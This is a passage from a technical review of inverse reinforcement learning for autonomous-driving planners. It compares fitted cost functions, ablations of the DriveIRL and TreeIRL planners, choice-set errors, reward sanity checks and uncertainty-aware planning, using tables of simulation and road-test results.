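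| Group | Weight on discomfort | Weight on closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.73 | 2.31 |
| Hurried | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Both together | 1.03 | 1.14 |

The pooled weights match neither group's weights, nor their average. In the earlier closing-in scene, where the larger weight determines the choice, slowing down has the lower pooled cost. Cautious drivers would also slow down, but hurried drivers would close in. The pooled cost may be an acceptable compromise for choosing the planner's own behaviour, but it gives wrong predictions for the hurried half of the traffic.

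Drivers may also share a cost but differ in how reliably they follow it, and the same driver may be less reliable in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state, so that

P(τ) ∝ exp(−Σₛ β(s) c(s)),

with the sum running over the states in the trajectory. Only the product of β and c appears in the formula. If a driver seems indifferent to closeness at night, the closeness may matter less to them then, or they may just see less well. Lerner notes that the two can't be separated with only one person, and therefore assumes several people who share a cost but have different patterns of unreliability. That assumption suits a laboratory task with a clear objective better than it suits traffic, and Lerner did not complete the planned experiments.

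Further evidence for fitting several costs comes from *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020). It used 270 recordings of cars driving through two roundabouts with little interference from others, 210 of them for fitting. The cost had three features: the squared difference from a desired speed set by the curve of the road, squared acceleration and squared jerk. One version grouped recordings with similar features into three clusters and fitted a cost to each. Another fitted a cost to each recording and, for a new car, averaged the costs of the recordings most like its recent driving.

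The average prediction error was 9.91 metres with a single cost function, 8.67 metres with three and 6.46 metres with the averaged individual cost functions. Ten students familiar with automated driving watched simulated drives from the three clusters, and their descriptions of each driver's preference largely agreed with the fitted cost functions.

The errors are still large, and Sun and colleagues report the individual costs at the number of neighbours that worked best, which makes that version look somewhat better than it is. The clustering also assumes that similar driving reflects similar costs. A short-sighted driver and an impatient one may end up in the same cluster, and the method will give them the same preferences.

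Distinguishing between drivers more finely also leaves less data for each cost. Using only the most similar recording gave the best predictions on simulated data, but on the real recordings, which were noisy and sparse, using the 19 most similar worked best.

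## What have planners shown about flawed features, demonstrations and candidate trajectories?

A short list of features limits the harm from a wrong driver model, but it may leave out something that drivers care about. Fitting the drivers' behaviour with only the remaining features then distorts their weights. For example, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, fitted a cost to the same lane changes twice, with and without a feature for the inconvenience that one driver causes another.

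### What courtesy does to the other weights

The recordings show 153 drivers moving into the lane on their left on Interstate 80 in California. Sun and colleagues used 100 of these lane changes for fitting and 53 for testing, with the maximum-entropy likelihood and the Laplace approximation. The courtesy feature compares two costs for the driver who has to make room:

courtesy cost = max(0, C_other − C_alt).

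C_other is that driver's cost given what the merging car does. C_alt is the lowest cost they could have had in an alternative situation, for example if the merging car had not been there. If the merge raises the other driver's cost from 2 to 5, the courtesy cost is 3. If it lowers their cost to 1, the courtesy cost is zero, because the formula does not count benefits to the other driver.

| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
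|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so a larger weight within a column doesn't mean a more important feature. But the ratio of the speed weight to the jerk weight falls by a factor of about 12,000 between the columns, although the drivers are the same. This is possibly because people who merge without making others brake also keep close to the speed of the traffic, so leaving courtesy out of the fit would make their care look like a preference about speed. The exact factor may not mean much, because the weights of features that vary together are hard to determine separately, and the paper gives no uncertainty for the weights.

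An extra feature can hardly make the fit to the training data worse, so the test data matter more. On the 53 test lane changes, adding courtesy to the cost function produced paths that were much closer to the recorded ones and left more room for the driver behind. In the highway study by Huang and colleagues, a feature for making others brake also reduced the test error.

Even with courtesy on the list, the designer must choose the alternative situation against which to measure it. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right at a junction as an automated car approaches from the left. If the alternative is that the automated car is absent, or does everything it can to help, the automated car gives way. If the alternative is that it carries on at its current speed, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so driving on adds no courtesy cost and the automated car goes first.

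A high weight on an incomplete feature can lead to stranger driving. In another simulation, something blocked the automated car's lane while a human driver approached in the opposite lane and a third car followed the automated one. The courtesy term covered the human driver but not the third car, so with a large enough weight on that term, the automated car reversed to keep the third car out of the human's way.

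Sun and colleagues warn that IRL may model human drivers well without producing the cost that a car should minimise. A fitted courtesy weight makes the car about as considerate as the recorded drivers, and a designer may want it to be more considerate.

### A planner in three parts

The lane-change study compared planned paths with recorded ones. Tests of Motional's planner, DriveIRL, give more direct evidence about driving, because Phan-Minh and colleagues changed one part of the planner at a time and had each version drive in simulation.

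In DriveIRL, a hand-written generator proposes trajectories along the route with constant accelerations, from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². A safety filter discards the dangerous ones, and a trained neural network scores the rest.

The filter tests whether the car could follow a candidate for one second and still stop safely. In the test, every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start, and the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² after the first second, with jerk of at most 3.5 m/s³. The filter discards the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres.

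In the opening example, the slower car is 40 metres ahead. The filter requires a gap of about 88 metres for holding speed, 69 for braking gently and 38 for braking hard. Only hard braking passes, so the planner brakes hard whatever the learned cost. A filter can therefore prevent harm from a wrong cost, but it can also rule out the manoeuvre that is best under a correct cost.

Phan-Minh and colleagues assembled 182,032 stretches of expert driving in Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, for a total of about 556 hours. They used three fifths of the stretches to train the scorer. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the planner to follow traffic well. The car was stationary throughout 29 per cent of the stretches. Only 6 per cent, about 34 hours, had a time gap of less than 1.7 seconds to the vehicle ahead.

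To learn more from rare situations, they multiplied each example's loss by (1 − P)², where P is the model's probability for the demonstrated trajectory. An example with P = 0.9 then counts for a hundredth of its usual amount, and one with P = 0.1 for 81 per cent. This brought the planner closer to the human path on turns and when following another vehicle closely. However, the fit no longer maximises the likelihood, so the scores no longer translate directly into how often drivers choose each option.

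### Removing one feature at a time

To test the features, Phan-Minh and colleagues removed one at a time, retrained the scorer, and ran it on 1,000 ten-second scenarios. The planner chose a new trajectory every 0.2 seconds while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. Safety and comfort are scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Tailgating means coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

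| Version | Safety | Comfort | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| No time to collision | 0.865 | 0.790 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| No distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | 0.862 | 0.817 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| No peak jerk | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| No peak sideways acceleration | 0.917 | 0.821 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| No link to the past second | 0.901 | 0.697 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
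| No speed limit | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.002 | 0.028 |

Over 1,000 scenarios, the collision rates correspond to about one collision with all the features and 55 without the time-to-collision feature. The other versions had at most four more collisions than the full one, which could easily be chance.

Removing time to collision had a surprisingly large effect, because the network still received the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. Dividing the distance by the relative speed gives the time to collision with that vehicle. Either the network didn't learn to do this reliably, or the extra collisions involved road users that weren't directly ahead when the planner made its choice. In both cases, the recordings contained the relevant information, but about 330 hours of training data did not make up for the missing feature.

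Removing peak jerk hardly affected comfort, while removing the link to the past second reduced comfort from 0.840 to 0.697. That link gives the network the car's positions, speeds and accelerations just before and after the present, which are enough to compute the jerk. A feature may therefore seem unimportant in such a test only because another feature on the list can substitute for it.

Without the jerk feature, the planner also stayed slightly closer to the human's path on average but tailgated almost twice as often, so ranking the two versions by similarity to the human would have put the worse one first.

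How the network combines the features also matters. A simpler network that had all the features, but scored each one separately and added the scores, had a collision rate of 0.018. A linear cost also adds separate terms, so it can avoid this problem only if the designer combines the relevant quantities beforehand, as a time gap combines distance and speed.

### The trajectory that stands in for the human

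The fit needs the human's path as its target, but that path is almost never among the candidates because people rarely drive with constant acceleration. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore discard candidates that might be unsafe and use the remaining one that is closest on average to the human's path. They also tried two other targets.

| Target during training | Safety | Comfort | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
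|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest safe candidate | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Closest candidate, safe or not | 0.873 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| The human's own path | 0.910 | 0.553 | 0.012 | 0.029 |

The higher collision rate in the second row can arise even if the human drivers weren't reckless. Suppose a driver brakes late but firmly and stops two metres behind a lorry. A candidate that brakes at a constant rate can stay near the driver's trajectory for most of the way and still touch the lorry. If it is the closest candidate, the fit lowers the cost of collisions, even though the driver avoided one.

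Using the human's path removes this approximation but makes the ride much less comfortable. Phan-Minh and colleagues explain that the human path comes from a different distribution from the candidates and isn't available when the planner drives. For instance, the human path has small irregularities that no candidate has. A network can learn to recognise the human path by these irregularities, but that doesn't help it choose among the candidates, since they all lack them.

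Demonstrations of good driving also leave out bad positions. During training, Phan-Minh and colleagues shifted the car's starting point at random, with a standard deviation of 1.2 metres along the road and 0.8 metres across it, and varied its heading and speed. Without these shifts, the tailgating rate rose from 0.015 to 0.055 and the safety score fell to 0.850. The average distance from the human's path stayed the same to within 0.001, so that measure alone would not have shown the difference.

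Each row reports a single result, so the tables don't show how much results would vary between training runs of the same version. The versions appear to have driven without the safety filter, which would have prevented some of the collisions. The large differences are still good evidence that a flawed feature list or training target makes a learned cost more dangerous.

### How much of the error comes from the generator

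A planner that scores candidate trajectories can only choose one of those candidates. In a test on six-second scenarios, Phan-Minh and colleagues scored the human's path, the candidate closest to it and the planner's choice.

| Trajectory | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Human's path | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Closest candidate | 0.984 | 0.880 |
| Planner's choice | 0.968 | 0.851 |

The closest candidate already had about three quarters of the planner's shortfall in comfort and about half of its shortfall in safety. This division is rough, because the closest candidate isn't necessarily the safest or most comfortable. But it suggests that, with this generator, a perfect copy of the human's preferences would have improved comfort only a little.

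### With and without the safety filter

Adding the filter doesn't change the cost, so the filter's effect can be measured separately. On 3,000 test scenarios, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006. Progress fell from 0.986 to 0.971 and comfort from 0.830 to 0.815.

The intelligent driver model, a car-following formula with no learned parts, had a collision rate of 0.005 and a better comfort score, 0.898, but it strayed almost twice as far from the human's path as the unfiltered planner did. The learned cost therefore made the car drive much more like a person than the formula did, but at most slightly more safely.

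On the Las Vegas Strip, the planner without the filter drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The safety driver took over where the test rules required it, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the planner drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the rules required every takeover. These drives showed that a planner with an inferred cost could handle heavy traffic and cars cutting in, but they were too short to show that the filter helped. Even if undesired behaviour had been equally common with the filter, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 miles would have been about 20 per cent.

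The simulations covered far more driving, but the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react. If the planner drives more slowly than the human did, a recorded car behind may run into it, so Phan-Minh and colleagues counted only collisions with vehicles in front. They regard their safety score as a lower bound for this reason. But replay can also make a planner look safer than it is. Leaving a longer gap than the human did would tempt real drivers to cut in, and the simulation misses this because the recorded vehicles stay in their lanes.

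### Options that the driver never had

The list of candidates affects what the planner learns as well as what it can do, because the fit treats every candidate as something the driver could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when this assumption is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

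Suppose the candidates in the three-manoeuvre example also include a lane change, with a discomfort of 0.5 and a closeness of 0.5, but traffic in the next lane blocked it for every driver. Nobody chose the lane change, although it is better than gentle braking on both features, so the model can fit the choices only if drivers care little about either feature. The weight on discomfort falls from 1.03 to 0.10, and the weight on closeness falls from 1.14 to −0.04. Including one option that drivers didn't have makes them appear almost indifferent to discomfort and slightly in favour of closeness.

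Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 cells with patches of lava. A simulated human picked the best path from one set of options, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming the human had chosen from a different set. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the right set, so it is negative if the mistake helps. The "best option" in the table is the best one in either set.

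| Options that the robot assumes | Could the human choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the human's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the human's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the human's options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the human's options and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the human's options and others | No | 2.06 |

Each mean covers 24 cases. The median regret was zero in every row, because most errors didn't change what the robot did. The mean in the last row comes largely from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

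The first two rows are mirror images, as a proof by Freedman and colleagues explains. If the human would make the same choice from either set, swapping the human's set with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. If each pair of sets is also equally likely to occur either way round, the expected regret is zero. This gives little reassurance about a particular planner, because its generator makes the same kind of error in every scene.

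The worst inferences occur when the human's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. If a person can only take long paths through lava, but the robot assumes they could have taken shorter paths with less lava, it infers that they like lava and long journeys. This can't happen when the robot's set includes every option the human had and the human had a real choice, because the set then contains something worse than what they chose. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set.

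That advice needs a qualification for driving. Adding the blocked lane change to a complete list of options still ruined the fit. Adding poor options does little harm, because drivers would have rejected them, but a generator shouldn't add attractive options without checking that the driver could have taken them. DriveIRL largely avoids this problem by learning only from driving within a lane and proposing only trajectories that follow the route. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of their sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the sizes of the regrets don't apply to traffic.

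### Replacing the generator with a tree search

DriveIRL's generator proposes much the same range of manoeuvres in every scene. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *TreeIRL* that most of these manoeuvres brake or accelerate too much for the situation. Sometimes none is suitable, and the filter may then discard them all. Their planner, also developed at Motional, replaces the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in a simple model of the traffic and uses most of its computation on the promising ones.

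Every half second, the search can choose one of five levels of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³. Over eight seconds, that allows about 153 billion sequences. The search makes 400 passes. In each one it:

1. follows the branches that have scored well or that it has seldom tried, until it reaches a new action
2. estimates the outcome by letting the intelligent driver model drive for the remaining time
3. updates the scores of all the actions that led there.

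After the search, the planner collects up to 100 trajectories, starting with the most visited branches, and passes them to a scorer trained by maximum-entropy IRL on 1,360 hours of human driving. The search controls only the speed along the centre of the lane and uses the most likely prediction of what other vehicles will do.

To find promising trajectories, the search uses a separate cost that Tomov and colleagues wrote by hand. It penalises squared jerk with a weight of 0.05, squared acceleration with a weight of 0.2, and differences from the speed limit with a weight of 0.1. A collision adds 10 times the square of the difference in speed, so hitting a stationary car at 8 m/s adds 640, compared with 0.2 for a jerk of 2 m/s³. TreeIRL uses the inferred cost only to choose among trajectories that the hand-written cost has already favoured, so its safety cannot be attributed to the inferred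 cost alone.

### Seven planners in simulation

Tomov and colleagues compared seven planners on 7,051 scenarios of 20 seconds each, based on recordings from Las Vegas. The other vehicles again replayed their recorded movements. The table counts only collisions that the planner could have avoided by slowing down, and gives progress relative to the human driver.

| Planner | Collisions | Left the drivable area | Progress | Comfort | Distance from human (m) |
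|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model | 2% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 4.53 |
| Imitation model | 5% | 3% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 3.86 |
| Self-play | 1% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.38 | 8.44 |
| Tree search alone | 1% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 3.82 |
| DriveIRL | 1% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.53 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 1% | 1% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 3.56 |
| TreeIRL | 1% | 1% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 3.75 |

The imitation model, which copies human paths without inferring a cost, stayed about as close to the human as TreeIRL did but had several times as many collisions. The self-play planner learned without human trajectories, in simulated traffic where one policy controls every car. It scored poorly on comfort and often left the road, but this may be only weak evidence against the approach, because Tomov and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of the method, Gigaflow. Its original developers had released neither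 code nor trained weights.

The last four planners had almost the same collision rate because most of the scenarios were easy. They differed more in 134 scenarios where another vehicle cut in at short range. Tomov and colleagues also tested these four on public roads in and around Las Vegas, for about 536 miles in total. The takeover counts in this table are calculated from the reported miles per takeover.

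| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in simulated cut-ins | 31% | 34% | 16% | 19% |
| Comfort in simulated cut-ins | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Miles on the road | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Takeovers for safety | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | No reports | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134 |
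| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

### Which part of the system made the difference?

Adding the filter to DriveIRL halved collisions in the simulated cut-ins and reduced safety takeovers per mile by almost four fifths, without changing the learned cost. The unfiltered planner must often have chosen trajectories that looked dangerous even though the generator offered safer ones. But the filtered car was slow or uncomfortable more often. Tomov and colleagues suggest that after the filter removed the dangerous trajectories, too few suitable ones remained, which would be a fault of the generator.

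The best evidence for the inferred cost is the comparison between tree search alone and TreeIRL. Both use the same search and smoothing software, but tree search alone follows its top trajectory, while TreeIRL uses the inferred cost to choose among up to 100. This reduced the collision rate in the cut-ins from 31 to 19 per cent and more than doubled the miles per safety takeover. If the two planners were equally safe and takeovers were independent, a takeover gap at least this large in TreeIRL's favour would arise only about 2 per cent of the time. Reports of jerky driving also fell, from one every 2.8 miles to one every 13.4. The inferred cost seems to have improved both safety and comfort, given candidates that were already reasonable.

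Besides using a different generator, TreeIRL gives more weight than DriveIRL to the first few seconds and to matching the human's speed when choosing the training target. The two planners also used different software to turn the chosen trajectory into commands for the car. Switching from one version of this software to the other increased the distance between sudden brake applications from 0.60 to 1.49 miles for tree search alone, but reduced it from 1.57 to 0.87 miles for DriveIRL, so each planner used the version that suited it. Some of the braking came from a delay between two programs, though a passenger could easily have blamed the cost function.

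DriveIRL's rate of safety takeovers was about 12.5 times TreeIRL's. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as close to two orders of magnitude safer on the road, but that is true only of takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead in ordinary following. DriveIRL had 25 of these in 64 miles, and TreeIRL had none in 268. TreeIRL's 15 takeovers included four at traffic lights and none for cut-ins.

The difference was much smaller in a detailed simulation of the whole car, where DriveIRL hit something in front in 5 per cent of 717 difficult scenarios and TreeIRL in 3 per cent. Safety drivers take over when a situation looks dangerous, so takeovers partly measure how safe the car feels. When Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have led to a collision. Takeovers can also affect the comfort results, because drivers often brake suddenly when they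 take over. On the road, the test team reported mild discomfort from braking every 3.2 miles with DriveIRL and every 12.8 miles with TreeIRL. A classifier that used only the car's recorded motion detected it more often with TreeIRL, every 16 miles compared with every 64 miles for DriveIRL.

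## What can be done about a cost that may be wrong?

Road tests are an expensive way to find errors in a cost function, and a takeover by the safety driver doesn't show which part of the planner caused it. A team can find many errors before road testing, starting with checks that need only the recordings and the fitted weights.

### Checking the data and the weights

The team should first check that every feature varies among the options within a scene. Rain varies between scenes but is the same for every option within one, so the fit can't determine its weight. To check combinations of features as well, the team can compute the smallest eigenvalue of the within-scene covariance matrix, which is the variance of the combination that varies least. This variance is 0.21 in the three-manoeuvre example, but adding a collision feature that is 0 for every option lowers it to 0. The team then has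 to choose the collision weight by hand or find scenes in which the feature varies.

The team can next check the signs of the weights, because a wrong sign often points to a fault elsewhere in the fit. In the earlier example, adding a lane change that traffic had blocked made the weight on closeness slightly negative. Forcing every weight to be nonnegative would hide this fault without fixing it, because the weight on closeness would only move from −0.04 to 0 and the planner would still not penalize tailgating. A neural network has no such weights, but the team can shorten a candidate's time to collision, keep its other inputs fixed and see whether the cost rises.

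To test stability, the team can refit the cost to many datasets drawn at random, with repeats, from the original. It should draw all of a driver's data together, because stretches from one driver resemble each other. In the closing-in scene, when each dataset had 100 independent choices, about one dataset in six led the planner to the wrong manoeuvre. If the 100 choices came from ten drivers who each did the same thing ten times, they would contain only as much information as ten choices, and almost four datasets in ten would lead the planner to the wrong manoeuvre. The team learns more from counting how often the planner's choice changes between refits than from the spread of the weights, since many changes in the weights are harmless.

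Refits can agree on a weight that the team knows little about. In the earlier collision example, every refit would give collisions a weight of 0, so the spread would be 0 even though this is the weight the team knows least about. The variance check catches this case, which is a good reason to run it first.

### Does bad driving cost the most?

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight sanity checks for hand-written rewards and suggested that the same checks could partly evaluate learned ones.

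One test compares two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. A cost fitted to five-second stretches can't score a whole trip, but the team can edit recorded drives so that the car hits the vehicle ahead, leaves the road or enters the oncoming lane. The edited version should always have a higher cost than the original. The fitted cost in the earlier collision scene fails this kind of test because it is lower for driving into the obstacle than for stopping.

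A cost can rank every such pair correctly and still accept far too much risk. Knox and colleagues therefore also calculate an indifference point, the probability of a crash at which a gamble is exactly as good as playing safe. If q is that probability, then

C(safe) = (1 − q) C(gamble succeeds) + q C(gamble ends in a crash).

In the collision scene, q was 1.4 per cent for a collision weight of 50, and it is inversely proportional to that weight. If the planner met one such choice every 100 kilometres and always ran that risk, it would crash about every 7,000 kilometres. Increasing that distance to a million kilometres would require a weight of 7,000. An engineer who looked only at the weights might well have thought 50 was cautious. The calculation needs repeating after every refit, because the collision weight matters only relative to the other weights.

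Knox and colleagues also warn about rewarding a way of driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, rather than its outcome. They call this shaping, using the term more broadly than for potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Learned costs are full of such features because they describe how people drive. A driving habit is usually harmless in the situations where people follow it, but keeping to the middle of the lane is wrong when passing a cyclist. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping. For a learned cost, this could mean judging the planner by a short list of outcomes, such as collisions, journey time and hard braking, instead of by the cost it minimises.

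Two further warning signs are outcomes that the reward omits and outcomes that it counts twice. Double counting is easy to overlook when a learned cost already penalizes following too closely and an engineer adds a hand-written penalty for the same behavior.

### Closeness to the recorded path

The last check is whether the planner drives well. The usual shortcut is to measure how far its path lies from the path the human took, but KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) shows that this can rank a dangerous path above a safe one. The recorded car travels at 100 km/h. One alternative stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h, which is safe. It falls 8.3 metres further behind every second, so its average distance from the recorded path is 18.75 metres. Another keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right and leaves the road. Its average distance is only 0.90 metres, so a team using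 this measure to choose between two costs would pick the one that produced the swerve off the road.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that KE:SAI helped develop, instead simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores safety, comfort and progress. In a simplified version, the slower car scores 0.70 and the swerving car 0. Most of the recorded-traffic studies described earlier measured distance, so their errors in metres are weak evidence about safety.

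NAVSIM follows one plan without letting the planner revise it, so it can't show small errors building up. The chipmaker NVIDIA, the research group OpenDriveLab and KE:SAI are organising a challenge that runs the full loop, giving the planner newly rendered camera images after each action. The organisers aim for a new plan every tenth of a second and limit the memory a planner can use, which rules out planners that do well only with unrealistic amounts of computing.

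A planner can pass a closed-loop test without a crash and still be unsafe. If it drives 1,000 random scenarios of 15 seconds each at 10 m/s without crashing, it has covered 150 kilometres. By the statistical rule of three, that result is still compatible with a crash every 50 kilometres. Simulation is therefore better for comparing two cost functions in difficult scenes than for showing that either is safe.

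### Inferring rules as well as preferences

Drivers avoid some things because they are forbidden or impossible, and fitting a cost function as if those options were available will distort its weights. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer such limits together with the preferences. Their method sorts the demonstrations into groups with different weights, then looks for states that nobody visited. It marks a state as forbidden if ruling it out makes the recorded behaviour sufficiently more probable.

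The blocked lane change shows why this can help. When the lane change is among the options, the best fit gives a typical recorded choice a probability of 25 per cent. Forbidding the lane change raises that probability to 45 per cent and restores the original weights.

However, the rule would be false outside those scenes, because changing lanes is not prohibited in general and traffic only happened to be in the way. Shah and colleagues found the same problem in their test, a six-by-six grid with 20 demonstrations. Half came from a simulated expert who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked dry cells that neither expert had reason to visit.

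The opposite error would be common on roads. The method considers only states that no demonstrator entered, so one driver crossing a solid line is enough to make crossing it look permissible. Drivers also often exceed speed limits. Writing traffic rules down is surely better than inferring them from people who sometimes break them.

### Teaching the cost about crashes

Recordings of good driving contain almost no crashes, but a computer can generate paths that crash. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, use such paths to train a neural network that assigns costs. For each scene, they sample trajectories that the car could physically follow and penalise the network by

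max(0, C(human) − C(τ) + m(τ)).

The penalty is zero once the cost of trajectory τ exceeds the cost of the human's by at least m(τ). Like Ratliff and colleagues' margin, m(τ) grows with distance from the human's path, but it also rises sharply if the trajectory hits something or leaves the road. The swerve in KE:SAI's example would therefore need a much higher cost than a harmless drift of the same size within the lane. Each update uses several of the worst violations in a scene, so training covers more of the bad trajectories.

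In tests on recorded drives, the planner had fewer collisions than most planners trained to predict the human's path directly, and stayed about as close to that path. Without further training, it also had fewer collisions than two other planners, SparseDrive and Alpamayo, on other real recordings. These results support adding artificial crashes to the training data, though the planner also differs from the others in ways besides this.

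The designers still choose the size of the margin for a crash. They also restrict every cost to a fixed range, which limits how strongly the planner can avoid small risks. Suppose the range is 0 to 1, a cautious manoeuvre costs 0.3 and a risky one costs 0.2 if it succeeds. Even if a crash has the maximum cost of 1, a planner that minimises expected cost will take the risky manoeuvre whenever the chance of a crash is below 12.5 per cent.

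Abouelazm and colleagues partly compensate for this by planning for the worst predicted case at first. Their network predicts several ways the traffic might develop. For the first part of the plan, the planner uses the highest cost across these predictions, because the car has to act before it is clear which one is right. For the later part, the planner averages the costs, weighting each prediction by its probability.

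The planner also accepts corrections while driving. If an outside source, such as a traffic light that broadcasts its state, reports a violation, the planner raises the cost of the affected part of the trajectory towards the maximum. This works much like a safety filter, except that after a partial correction the planner can still choose the trajectory if every alternative is worse.

### Carrying uncertainty into the plan

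A planner that uses the average of many possible costs ignores how much they vary. Suppose the cost function is refitted five times. Manoeuvre A costs 3 under every refit, while manoeuvre B costs 2 under four of them and 6 under the fifth. B has the lower average, 2.8, so a planner that uses the average picks B. A planner that uses the average of the worst fifth of the costs compares 3 with 6 and picks A. The average over the worst fraction of costs is called conditional value at risk, and the choice of fraction determines how cautious the planner is.

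The best evidence that such caution helps comes from driving off road. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum-entropy IRL to train a network that learns a cost for each patch of ground from human driving and estimates how uncertain that cost is. A second training task teaches the network to fill in terrain that the sensors can't yet see. The correct answers come from later in the same drive, when the vehicle was closer, so nobody has to label them. On a real vehicle, filling in the terrain and adapting to risk together reduced navigation errors by 80 per cent and made the vehicle 5 per cent faster.

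The gain in speed is notable because caution usually slows a vehicle down. A vehicle with an estimate of where its cost is uncertain can slow down there and drive normally elsewhere. But Triest and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two changes, and unlike other drivers, hidden ground doesn't react to the vehicle. The method also depends on the uncertainty estimate being large where the cost is wrong. If every refit gave collisions a weight of 0, the refits would agree on that weight, and the estimate would be small despite the error.

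### When the planner's car handles differently

Demonstrations under several dynamics would help to find a cost that carries over to a new vehicle or road surface, but a team may have only one set. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculate how much a planner can lose when its dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. Let d be the largest total difference in next-state probabilities for any action, and R the largest reward per step. Compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment, the loss is at most

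γRd / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, an error of one percentage point in the chance of sliding (d = 0.02) could worsen the total by up to 1.8, when the largest possible total is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198, but the largest possible total is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

An example from Viano and colleagues can be adapted to driving. A skilled driver on an icy road always steers correctly but slides onto the verge on one trip in ten. The planner's car has good tyres and never slides. Standard maximum-entropy IRL looks for a policy that reaches each state as often as the driver did, so it treats the accidental slides as a preference, and the car has to steer onto the verge deliberately on one trip in ten to match them. If the road is worth 1 per step and the verge −1, this lowers the car's expected discounted return by 1.8 at γ = 0.9.

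One solution adds an imaginary opponent during training, which takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. If that probability is one in ten, the opponent accounts for all the slides. The planner then learns to steer correctly every time, and the loss in this example falls to zero.

In grid-world tests, standard IRL performed worse as the demonstrator's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust version stayed close to the best possible performance. The robust version did slightly worse than standard IRL when the demonstrator's environment had little noise, because its plan allowed for an opponent that was absent. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the opponent's probability to about half the estimated value of d, which requires a rough idea of how the two environments differ. Engineers can measure this difference when the tyres or load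 change, but it is harder to measure when the city changes, because it lies in how other drivers respond.

### Writing the reward instead

All of these remedies add hand-made assumptions to an inferred cost, so a team might reasonably consider writing the whole cost function by hand instead. It would specify a reward and use reinforcement learning to train a policy by trial and error in simulation.

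Hand-written driving rewards had a poor record for a long time. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 had included reward shaping. They could calculate returns for nine of the rewards. In seven, a car that crashed halfway through its trip scored higher than one that stayed parked. Under even the most cautious of the nine, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do in the United States. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory.

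Later work repeated some of the mistakes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found nine publications whose rewards left out comfort. Many others gave every collision the same penalty, whether it was a low-speed bump or a high-speed impact with a pedestrian. The review found no established way to validate a driving reward.

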